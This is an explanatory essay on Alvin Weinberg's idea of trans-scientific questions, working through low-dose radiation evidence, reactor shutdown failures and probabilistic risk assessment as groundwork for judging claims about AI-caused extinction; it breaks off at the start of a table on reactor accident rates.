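# Trans-scientific questions and what scientists can claim about AI catastrophe

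## What is a trans-scientific question?

A trans-scientific question is a question of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the term in 1972, during the public debate over nuclear power in the United States. His main examples, both from that debate, were how much harm very small doses of radiation do and how likely a catastrophic reactor accident is. Officials needed answers, and scientists had opinions, often strong ones. Weinberg held that these opinions did not have the standing of scientific results and that scientists who voiced them should say so.

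There is now a similar argument about artificial intelligence. In 2023 a group of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Other scientists think the danger is remote or imaginary, and people on both sides speak as experts. Weinberg's idea is relevant to which questions that expertise can answer.

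### Weinberg and the division of labour

Weinberg (1915–2006) helped develop the nuclear technology he wrote about. After a doctorate in mathematical biophysics at Chicago, he joined the Manhattan Project in 1941 and worked under the physicist Eugene Wigner on the design of reactors for making plutonium. Roberto and Nestor (2014), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, trace the pressurised water reactor, which the US Navy and later the power industry adopted, to a note he wrote in 1944 and an analysis he completed with a colleague two years later. From 1955 to 1973 he directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research centre in Tennessee, which built a dozen reactors under his leadership. He promoted nuclear power all his life, but his worries about its safety put him at odds with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that funded the laboratory. Wadsworth (2008), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, recounts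 that in 1972, the year Weinberg published his article on trans-science, the company that ran Oak Ridge told him it was firing him.

Weinberg began *Science and Trans-Science* by questioning the common assumption that, on public issues with a technical side, scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends. On this view, scientists say whether a trip to the moon is feasible, or whether a fleet of supersonic airliners would cause more skin cancer, and politicians say whether the country should go ahead. Weinberg thought this division too simple even where the science is clear, because a political end has repercussions that only scientists can work out, each repercussion calls for its own moral judgement, and a technical means usually has consequences that are not technical.

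In *Trans-science as a vocation*, the sociologist Eyal (2019) identifies this division of labour with the position of Max Weber, who argued a century ago that scientists can tell people what they are able to do but never what they should do. Weber was separating facts from values, but Weinberg's difficulty arises with questions of fact. The politician asks the scientist a factual question, as the division of labour prescribes, and the scientist has no scientific answer. Eyal adds that although Weinberg wrote of questions that "can be asked" of science, in practice somebody will ask them. A regulator, for example, has to set some limit on radiation, and has nobody better to ask than the people who study it.

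### The definition and the working criterion

Weinberg defined trans-scientific questions as ones that are, "epistemologically speaking, questions of fact and can be stated in the language of science", and yet are "unanswerable by science". Such questions have true answers. For example, a small dose of radiation either raises the mutation rate by half a per cent or does not, regardless of anyone's views on nuclear power, but scientists have no procedure for finding out which.

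Further into the article, Weinberg used a milder test than unanswerability. A question counts as trans-scientific if neither existing knowledge nor research that scientists could do "reasonably rapidly and without disproportionate expense" would answer it. Whether a question qualifies then depends on when it is asked, how soon somebody must decide, and how much an answer is worth. A ten-year study may be justified for a pollutant that everybody breathes but not for a food dye. A question can also stop being trans-scientific when somebody invents a cheaper instrument.

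Weinberg's strict definition and his milder test do not pick out the same questions. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who worked on science policy, noticed this at once and wrote to *Minerva*, the journal that had published the article. He said Weinberg's examples mixed questions that the institutions of science can never answer with questions that they cannot answer yet. His complaint is fair. The milder test is more usable because nobody who applies it has to prove that an answer will never come.

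Weinberg later drew the boundary differently, in his 1986 essay *Science and Its Limits*. In his definition, science covers events that are fully determined or whose probability scientists can state precisely, and trans-science covers events whose probability is itself highly uncertain. He called this boundary "somewhat fuzzy". In his examples, scientists could say what caused the smog in Los Angeles, and so what to control, but not how many cancers would result from a dose equal to a tenth of natural background radiation.

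### Three senses of the term

Weinberg saw that his own examples lay beyond science for different reasons, and he separated three.

Questions about low doses and rare accidents are trans-scientific in a practical sense. Experiments could in principle answer them, but nobody can carry those experiments out. Weinberg estimated that directly testing a dose near the legal limit of the time would take about eight billion mice, and that directly counting reactor accidents would take roughly a thousand reactors running for ten thousand years.

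Weinberg found a similar problem in engineering. Engineers can build a jet engine, run it and fix whatever breaks, but they cannot build a full-sized trial copy of the Aswan Dam or a large breeder reactor. Such a structure may be used for a hundred years, and nobody would wait for a copy to show its weaknesses before starting the next one. Engineers also have schedules and budgets, so they decide using the data they have. If they are unsure how much a new alloy will creep (slowly deform under load), they make the part stronger than they expect it needs to be. Weinberg called this skill engineering judgement, as engineers themselves do. It leads to good decisions without answering the question, but overbuilding costs money. That is one reason engineers keep collecting data, since the more they know, the less they have to overbuild. Engineering judgement also depends on knowing which choice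 is the cautious one, which is usually obvious with a beam.

The variability sense covers questions that a larger study would not help answer, because the outcome depends on particular people or on a unique event. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy had to estimate what the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would do. Physicists can predict the path of a single object if they know its position, its velocity and the forces on it. With atoms they can at least predict the statistics, since all hydrogen atoms are the same. People differ from one another and are conscious of what they do, so social scientists can at best predict how large groups behave on average. Weinberg extended the point to single events that depend on the combined actions of many people. He believed the limit was too basic for progress in the social sciences to remove, except perhaps in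 economics, but he offered this as his impression and gave little argument for it.

The value sense covers questions about what is worth doing. Weinberg's example was how to set priorities among the sciences, such as whether a government should spend its next grant on high-energy physics or biology, or on pure or applied research. Roberto and Nestor report that his published criteria for such choices had angered high-energy physicists and behavioural scientists, who thought he undervalued their fields. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was more hopeful in *The Republic of Science*. He held that scientists share standards of merit across fields from astronomy to medicine, and that grants should follow those standards. Yet when he compared physics with biology, he credited physics with accuracy and theoretical scope, and biology with the greater interest of living things. No measurement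 determines how much accuracy makes up for how much interest, and this is the kind of question Weinberg had in mind.

The value sense fits poorly with a definition that covers only questions of fact. Eyal sets it aside, and notes that Weinberg left it out of the shorter version of his argument, published in *Science* the same year. The new idea lies in the practical and variability senses. The value sense is still a useful label, because a question that looks purely factual can contain a value judgement.

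### The safety rods

Weinberg's clearest illustration of the limits of science involves the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which engineers call a scram. Safety rods enter the core and absorb neutrons, which ends the chain reaction. A reactor may need a scram when its turbine trips (suddenly shuts off), because the steam loses its normal way out while the core is still producing heat.

Weinberg considered what would happen if every rod in a boiling water reactor failed at the moment the turbine tripped. No expert disputed that a catastrophe would follow unless someone took further countermeasures, and he treated this as settled science. But he concluded that whether all the rods could ever fail together was a trans-scientific question. Everyone who had studied it agreed that the probability was extremely small, yet some experts insisted that the event was not credible, while others with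 equally sound credentials would not go that far.

Suppose a reactor has 185 rods, and each fails once in a hundred attempts, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail together is then 1 in 10³⁷⁰, which is negligible. But a single fault that holds back many rods at once makes this calculation invalid, and tests of individual rods reveal little about such faults. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018), a history of the dispute written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, dates the warning about shared causes to 1969. Regulators and the industry then spent the 1970s arguing over the failure rate. Estimates for existing designs ranged from as high as one in a thousand reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) to well below one in ten million, a difference of at least ten thousandfold, and neither side had a way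 to measure the rate.

Later reactor failures provided some evidence. On 28 June 1980 operators began a routine shutdown of Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, and 76 of its 185 control rods did not go in fully, all of them on the east side of the core. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 59 rods were still partly out after a second attempt and 47 after a third. A fourth attempt inserted them all, about fifteen minutes after the first. Investigators suspected that water had collected in the vessel and pipes that received the outflow from the rod drives on that side, which would mean that one fault had stopped all 76 rods. In February 1983 a pressurised water reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically twice in four days, and operators shut it down by hand each time. Lochbaum reports that either of two circuit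 breakers would have released all the rods, but that the same poor maintenance had jammed both.

Neither case was the event Weinberg described. At Browns Ferry more than half the rods went in at the first attempt, with the reactor already at reduced power, and at Salem the manual shutdown worked. These failures do show that a shared fault can disable many rods together. The frequency of complete failure is harder to establish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, put the failure rate of the shutdown system at probably less than one in ten thousand demands, and found no total failure since 1984. Its calculated bounds still differed by a factor of about thirty, and narrowing them was expected to take many more years of operation. The 1970s range was in failures per year and the later one is in failures per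 demand, so the two can't be compared exactly, but the disagreement seems to have shrunk a good deal, mostly at the pace at which reactors accumulate operating experience.

Weinberg's two statements about the rods differ in form as well as in certainty. A conditional claim is a claim about what would happen if stated conditions held, and it leaves open how likely the conditions are. The chance of disaster by this one route is a product:

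P(disaster by this route) = P(all rods fail as the turbine trips, with no countermeasure) × P(disaster, given that failure)

According to physics, the conditional probability of disaster if the rods fail is close to 1. Engineers need that result to know what to guard against. But multiplying the chance that the rods fail by a number close to 1 barely changes it, so the chance of disaster remains just as uncertain. An expert can be right about a consequence without having any special knowledge of how likely its cause is.

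Listeners easily forget that a claim is conditional. Weinberg complained that once the public began to discuss an unlikely event in a reactor, it seemed more plausible than the specialists had intended. People can also make the reverse mistake and dismiss a sound conditional claim because they find its condition far-fetched.

### Unsolved questions, value questions and pseudoscience

Feasible research could settle most open questions in science. Weinberg's example was the emergency cooling system of a pressurised water reactor, which is supposed to flood the core if the normal water supply fails. Small experiments in Idaho had cast doubt on the system, other experts challenged the experiments, and the dispute spread to public hearings. Weinberg still classed the issue as scientific because further experiment and analysis could clearly decide it. A question is trans-scientific only if no one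 can name a feasible piece of work that would settle it, however public or heated the disagreement among experts.

A pure value question would remain even if all the facts were known. Weinberg distinguished scientific, trans-scientific and value questions about the supersonic airliner. He regarded the link between stronger sunlight and skin cancer as established science. How the engines' exhaust would affect the ozone layer was partly a scientific and partly a trans-scientific question, because there was little direct evidence. Whether to build the aircraft, given its cost and the other uses for the money, was a question of values, which he left to politics. Someone who calls both the ozone question and the building decision "trans-scientific" confuses a gap in knowledge with a conflict of aims.

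Pseudoscience is a fault in how people try to answer a question. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Immanuel Velikovsky explained ancient myths by near-collisions between planets. Scientists refused to take him seriously because, in Weinberg's account, he had not followed the rules they use to test one another's claims. Calling a question trans-scientific implies no such fault. Careful people have to ask how likely a reactor accident is, and their answers can be more or less disciplined. Someone who misuses the existing evidence when answering such a question has still made an ordinary scientific mistake.

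### Terms for the question about AI

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of a global disaster, with human extinction as the extreme case. Much of the literature instead discusses existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining this as the potential for human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The reference to thriving introduces a value judgement, since people disagree about what a thriving humanity would be. *Democratising Risk* argues for separating the study of such risks from the ethics of how bad extinction would be. This separation works well for extinction, because whether any humans are alive does not depend on anyone's values.

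An extinction probability is a stated chance that AI causes human extinction by a given date. The date matters because one person can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a much higher one for 2100. Conditions matter too. Suppose someone puts the chance at 10 per cent if companies build machines more capable than any human, and sees a 50 per cent chance that they will. Their unconditional figure for extinction by that route is 5 per cent.

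Some probabilities are frequencies observed by counting past cases. Weinberg noted that statisticians could predict very well how many Americans would die in car accidents in 1986, and that about one dam in ten thousand fails each year, based on many hundreds of thousands of dam-years of experience. The past cases counted are called the reference class, and choosing them takes some judgement because they have to be similar enough to the new case.

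A model-based probability comes from a calculation about how an event could happen. Engineers estimate how often the parts of a system fail, work out which combinations of failures would make the whole system fail, and add up the results. The 2003 shutdown figures are of this kind. Such calculations can cover an event that has never occurred, but any flaw in the model affects the result, and Weinberg observed that nobody can prove the list of possible failures is complete.

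A subjective probability is a number that expresses one person's degree of belief, whether or not it is based on data or a model. Eyal describes Bayesian statistics as a way to revise such beliefs as evidence comes in, which makes them more orderly but doesn't turn them into observed frequencies. Weinberg used subjective probabilities himself. Lochbaum reports that Weinberg and the engineer Chauncey Starr publicly likened the chance of a serious reactor accident to that of an airliner plunging into Yankee Stadium during a World Series game. Power reactors had not run nearly long enough for anyone to measure such a rate by counting accidents. Readers can't tell from a figure like "one in ten thousand" alone whether it came from dam records, a calculation or a hunch.

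Whether AI will cause human extinction by the end of this century is a question of fact that can be stated in plain scientific terms. Experts disagree about the probability. Could scientists establish it from what they already know, or from research of reasonable length and cost? If not, is the obstacle the size of the study, the dependence on particular people and unrepeatable events, or a value judgement in how the question is worded?

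## Has science since answered the question about low doses of radiation?

Weinberg's first example of a question that would take too large a study to answer was how a small dose of X-rays affects the mutation rate in mice. He was writing during a bitter dispute over low-level radiation that set John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin against most nuclear scientists. Since then, researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of exposed people for decades. They still cannot measure the harm from a single dose as small as the one Weinberg chose, but they have found evidence of harm at doses much closer to it.

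### Why the experiment needs eight billion mice

Weinberg started from high-dose experiments in which 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the natural mutation rate in mice. For X-rays, a roentgen is about one rem, the unit American regulators use for doses to people. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem (0.15 rem) raises the mutation rate by 0.15/30, or 0.5 per cent. Standard-setters at the time accepted a dose of about 150 millirem a year for members of the public. Weinberg estimated that detecting the 0.5 per cent increase would take eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

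He did not show his working, but a textbook calculation reproduces both numbers. Suppose experimenters split N mice into two equal groups and irradiate one. Let m be the chance that an unexposed mouse carries a new mutation of the kind they count, and let d be the fractional increase they hope to detect, here 0.005. They should then expect (N/2) × m × d extra mutations in the irradiated group. But the two counts would differ by chance even if the radiation did nothing. For rare, independent events the variance of a count equals its average, so the standard deviation of the difference between the groups is about √(Nm). To claim an effect, the experimenters need a surplus of at least z standard deviations, where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence and 0.253 for 60 per cent (counting only increases). Setting the expected surplus equal to that threshold gives:

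N = 4z² / (d²m)

With m at 5.3 in 100,000, the formula gives about 8.2 billion mice at 95 per cent and 194 million at 60 per cent. This calculation is a reconstruction, because Weinberg printed no value for m. The value used here fits his results and probably comes from the unexposed control mice of W. L. Russell, a geneticist at Oak Ridge. Two checks on the calculation do not depend on m. The ratio between the two totals should be about 42, and the ratio of Weinberg's figures is 41. He also wrote in a footnote that a dose 30 times larger would still take about 10 million mice, and the formula gives about 9 million (8 billion divided by 30²).

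Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of mice needed, so a test at 75 millirem would take about 32 billion. Even the original experiment with 8 billion mice would be weak. If the radiation did raise the rate by exactly half a per cent, the observed surplus would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time.

The half per cent was an assumption. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence, from comparing X-rays with more densely ionising radiation, that the effect of X-rays at low doses rose with the square of the dose. If so, the increase at 150 millirem would be 200 times smaller, and the experiment would need 40,000 times as many mice. He thought this evidence suggestive but not definitive, because it too relied on extrapolating from higher doses.

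### The linear no-threshold model and its rivals

Regulators worry mostly about cancer in people, which raises the same difficulty. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers (tumours, as distinct from blood cancers such as leukaemia), and a small dose can add very little to that. Regulators estimate the addition with the linear no-threshold model. They take the excess risk per unit of dose from the range where researchers can see it, and assume that the same proportion holds all the way down to zero:

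excess relative risk = β × dose

The excess relative risk is the cancer rate among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people, minus 1. Researchers usually give the slope β per gray, a unit of absorbed dose. For X-rays and gamma rays, a gray is about 100 rem, so Weinberg's 150 millirem is about 1.5 milligrays (mGy).

The rival models differ from this one mainly at low doses. In a threshold model, the excess risk is zero until the dose reaches some minimum. In a linear-quadratic model, a second term, proportional to the square of the dose, makes the curve steeper at high doses and shallower at low ones. Supporters of hormesis believe that low doses protect people, which would make the excess risk negative. Many radiation scientists keep the straight line but reduce its slope for low doses and low dose rates, and the size of the reduction is again a matter of judgement.

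The biological argument for a straight line starts from the fact that radiation delivers its energy in separate tracks. At very low doses, most cells receive no track. Lowering the dose further reduces the number of cells hit but not the damage from each hit, so the harm should fall in proportion to the dose. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track could do no harm. They thought this unlikely. The NRC still relied on that argument in the radiation rule it proposed in July 2026, though it acknowledged that repair and adaptive responses in cells complicate a simple extrapolation.

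Evidence for hormesis is weaker than its supporters suggest. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes studies that found less cancer in places with more natural radiation. Such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. In Misasa, a Japanese spa area known for its radon, lung cancer mortality was far below the national average. But when researchers later divided the residents by the radon level in their houses, cancer mortality did not differ between the groups.

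### Evidence from bomb survivors and nuclear workers

The main evidence on radiation and cancer comes from the Life Span Study, which follows survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, a review of the study's history and uses, its first report, in 1962, confirmed extra deaths from leukaemia but no other effect on mortality. Reports in 1964 and 1965 showed extra deaths from solid cancer among heavily exposed survivors. This excess had become large enough to see without a new experiment, because more survivors had died.

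The survivors' risk of solid cancer rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mGy, or 10 rem. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many regulators follow, concluded in 2007 that chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect as doses fall below this level. The survivors received their doses almost instantly, whereas nuclear workers and people living near power stations receive theirs over years. If slow exposure gives cells time to repair the damage, the risk per unit of dose would be lower for these groups than for the survivors.

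Studies of nuclear workers address this directly. The largest, the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), pools workers from France, Britain and the United States who wore personal dosimeters. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues published the current version in 2023, covering 309,932 workers, 10.7 million person-years of follow-up (a person-year is one person followed for one year) and 28,089 deaths from solid cancer. CNSC's *INWORKS*, a summary by the Canadian nuclear regulator, compares it with the survivor study, which has about 3.1 million person-years. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) analysed the British registry separately in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, which covers 167,003 workers followed for an average of 32 years.

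| Group and year of analysis | Excess relative risk of cancer death per gray | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb survivors, 2022 | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.54 (95%) | CNSC |
| INWORKS, 2015 | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.79 (90%) | CNSC |
| INWORKS, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 (90%) | CNSC |
| British workers, 2018 | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.53 (90%) | Haylock and colleagues |

The first three rows cover solid cancers, and the last covers all cancers except leukaemia. Haylock and colleagues gave their slope per sievert, which for gamma rays is the same as per gray.

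The workers' slope is close to the survivors', though the workers accumulated their doses over whole careers. That counts against the idea that slow exposure is much safer, but the workers' interval is wide enough to allow a moderate difference. The British slope is about half the pooled one, and the two intervals overlap. In *Worker studies and their interpretation* (2025), the INWORKS researchers Richardson, Laurier and colleagues replied to a critic who found such differences between groups of workers hard to interpret. Some spread is expected when each group contributes only a few of the deaths that radiation may have caused.

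The results at low doses matter more for Weinberg's question. When Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues kept only the data for cumulative doses up to 100 mGy, the slope roughly doubled and its interval widened. The steeper slope may be partly due to chance, but a threshold near 100 mGy would have pushed the slope towards zero. They also left out deaths from lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lung, because smoking and asbestos cause many of these, and the result changed only modestly. Later INWORKS papers, including *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024), examine how the effect varies with time and between types of cancer. They draw on the same workers, so they don't independently support the slope.

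The two versions of INWORKS also show how slowly this kind of evidence accumulates. From the 2015 version to the 2023 version, the number of solid cancer deaths rose by 56 per cent, from 17,957 to 28,089, but the interval narrowed by only about 18 per cent, which is close to what the square in the mouse formula implies. Halving the interval would take about four times as many deaths.

If the 2023 slope holds down to Weinberg's 1.5 mGy, then among 100,000 people who each received that dose once, about 16 (interval 8 to 23) would die of solid cancer because of the radiation, in addition to the 20,000 who would die of solid cancer anyway. A version of the mouse formula adjusted for a common outcome suggests that detecting those 16 deaths directly would take about 70 million people, half of them exposed, all followed until death. Even that might not be enough, because people can't be assigned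 to doses as mice can. A tiny difference in smoking between the two groups would have a larger effect than the radiation, and adding more people would not remove it. The range from 8 to 23 also excludes the largest uncertainty, which is whether the straight line holds at such low doses. If there were a threshold above 1.5 mGy, the radiation would cause none of these deaths.

The survivor data alone left open whether radiation is harmful below about 10 rem. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC cited a 2020 review of studies at 10 rem and less. The review concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. If that is right, the range in which radiation might be harmless has shrunk tenfold, and its upper end is now about seven times Weinberg's dose. Someone who received 150 millirem a year for 30 years would accumulate 4.5 rem, well inside the range where INWORKS shows an effect.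 So there is now direct evidence about decades of exposure at the old limit, but not about a single year of it.

Some people dispute this reading. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) summarises a report by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre. They concluded that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below 10 rem at low dose rates, and that many of the studies were flawed and contradicted one another. The Health Physics Society, a professional body, takes a similar view of doses below that level. But small studies would often miss an effect of the size the linear model predicts, so their lack of significant results is weak evidence of safety. Researchers pooled the worker data to overcome this problem, and the pooled data do show an effect.

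### The dispute over American standards

The NRC has never treated the linear model as proven. When it last overhauled its radiation standards, in 1991, it wrote that scientists had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer or, if they do, whether the risk is proportional to the dose. It adopted the model as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. It also required its licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA, so meeting the legal limit was not enough.

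In 2015, three petitioners asked the NRC to drop the linear no-threshold model, arguing mainly that low doses are beneficial. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* reports that the agency refused in 2021, saying that nobody had convincingly demonstrated a threshold and that scientists still disagreed. The agency also kept ALARA, telling the petitioners that the rule required reasonable measures and did not require the lowest possible dose.

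President Trump reopened the matter on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. He directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which it would require no further precautions. The order calls for "science-based radiation limits" and describes the existing approach as flawed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, removed ALARA from its rules first. By early 2026, the NRC's draft would have dropped the linear model as well, according to anonymous sources in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

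The proposal the NRC published on 15 July 2026 kept the model. The agency had found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by, and it concluded that the evidence did not support a fixed limit for cancer. The annual limits would remain 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Some workers could exceed their limit in a given year if they stayed within a multi-year cap, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case. The NRC would replace ALARA with a series of doses below the limits, each of which would trigger more precautions.

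The change was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. The public could comment until 31 August, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the final rules were due in November. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reported that the change could take effect early in 2027.

The NRC's account suggests that a policy judgement drove the change. The agency wrote that the main problem was how licensees and inspectors applied the standards, and that fear of enforcement had pushed companies to reduce doses with no sensible stopping point. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told an interviewer that the reforms responded to urgent demand for electricity from data centres and industry. Lawyers at Holland & Knight saw little new evidence on the linear model since the review that ended in 2021 (*NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection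 Framework*, Mondaq, 2026). The main new study, the 2023 version of INWORKS, strengthened the case that low doses do harm.

There can be good reasons to change a policy even when the evidence has not changed. How much a company should spend to avoid a very small and uncertain risk is a value question, which ALARA left open by requiring doses to be as low as "reasonably" achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that the principle was fair but that people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists answered that without the principle, companies would lose their incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimated that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, a modest sum, though the agency said it could not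 quantify every benefit.

The NRC's reasoning is harder to defend where it proposes to keep the straight line but give less weight to the absence of a threshold, because it also says that science has not established a threshold. If the line does run to zero, very small doses carry very small risks. Someone may decide that removing those risks is not worth the cost, but that is no reason to think the model overstates them.

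Science has partly answered Weinberg's question. Nobody knows what a dose of 150 millirem does, and no feasible study would show it. But by 2026 scientists had learned enough that an agency ordered to consider whether there is a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer could not find the evidence for one. They could learn this because people had received large, medium and small doses, so researchers could start with doses that caused observable harm and work down to smaller ones.

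## Can the probability of an unprecedented disaster be calculated?

When Weinberg wrote in 1972, no American power reactor had had a catastrophic accident, so engineers had to work out the probability of one from the smaller failures they had seen.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency first estimated the likelihood by polling experts, and settled on a range around one in a million per reactor-year. It also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

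### How a fault tree works

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts. Its main tool is the fault tree. An engineer starts with an unwanted event, such as a total loss of cooling, and lists its direct causes. The engineer then lists the causes of those causes, and continues until every branch ends in a part whose failure rate is known from tests or service. If an event requires several independent causes at once, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, the probabilities can be roughly added, provided they are small.

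Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. Cooling is lost only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flooded room or the same mistake in maintenance. Both pumps can then fail through one shared fault or through two separate faults that happen to coincide:

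(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051, or about one in 20,000

This is about 50 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. Adding a third identical pump would make it about a thousand times less likely that separate faults stop all the pumps at once, but it would lower the total by less than 2 per cent, because the shared fault would stop the third pump too. Adding a pump of a different make, in a different room, would lower the total much more.

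The rest of the tree works the same way. If both pumps need the same electricity supply, and it fails once in 10,000 demands, the engineer adds 0.0001 and gets about 0.00015. If the reactor needs the pumps once in a hundred years, the yearly chance of losing cooling is 0.01 × 0.00015, or about 1.5 in a million. A full assessment adds up many such sequences.

The 5 per cent is the least certain number here. As with the safety rods, tests of single parts reveal little about shared faults. The shared fault in this example would appear only about once in 20,000 demands on the pair, so the service records of many plants might contain one case or none.

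Weinberg thought such calculations "obviously suspect", partly because the list of failures might be incomplete. Leaving out a possible failure always makes the total too low. If the listed failures add up to one in 10 million per reactor-year, and the engineers have overlooked one with a chance of one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the true probability is about 100 times the calculated one.

He was also suspicious because the totals were too small to test. At one in 10 million, his imaginary programme of 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years would produce one accident on average. But if accidents are independent, the chance of seeing none in that time is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. If the true rate were twice as high, it would still be about 14 per cent. So even 10,000 years without an accident would not show whether the estimate was right or half the true value.

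### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full-scale assessment was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They calculated that most core melts would kill few people or none, because the containment building and the weather would usually limit the harm.

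The executive summary put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It described other disasters as about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The charts behind that comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. The team reported later cancer deaths separately because it had no matching data for fires or dam failures. It estimated that its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The team calculated the risk but left society at large to judge whether it was acceptable.

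When the study appeared, reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record gave little support to the calculated figure. If the true rate had been one melt in 200 reactor-years, a hundred times the calculated rate, there would still have been a 37 per cent chance of seeing no melts by then.

Members of Congress had misgivings, especially about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the fault-tree method as the best available and the study as a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were convinced that the team had greatly understated the margins of error. They cited thin data, questionable statistics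 and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a shared cause. They also found that the summary described the study poorly and was open to misuse. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he had no reason to think that Rasmussen's group had misstated the risk in either direction, but he was sure it had understated the uncertainty.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the criticism. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But it also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC later said the summary had presented its very low probabilities with more assurance than the calculations justified.

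Some engineers thought that Lewis had gone too far. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared his findings with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, and could not have understated it by more than a factor of 4. But it also estimated that the study's error bars were 13 times too small, which supports Lewis's main point. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the predictions with operating experience, repeated the institute's milder view that the error bars may have been understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

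### The accident record

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. American water reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then. If the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of one in the first 400 was about 2 per cent. Either the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low, and one accident was not enough to tell which.

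In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. Its operators had disabled several protections and brought it into an unstable state. Because of a design flaw, the control rods briefly increased the power as they began to enter the core. Rasmussen's team had studied only American water-cooled reactors, so the accident did not directly test their figures. But it showed that a safety device can itself start a disaster, a possibility an engineer would miss by considering only whether the device works or fails.

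The March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a very large-scale example of failures with a shared cause. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The plant had plenty of backup generators, but most of them stood where one wave could disable them, and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators and the electrical equipment connected to them. Three reactors melted down. One air-cooled generator at unit 6 kept running, and the operators used it to save units 5 and 6.

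The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. The observed rate of accidents depends on which events count.

| What is counted | Number | Rate, using 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
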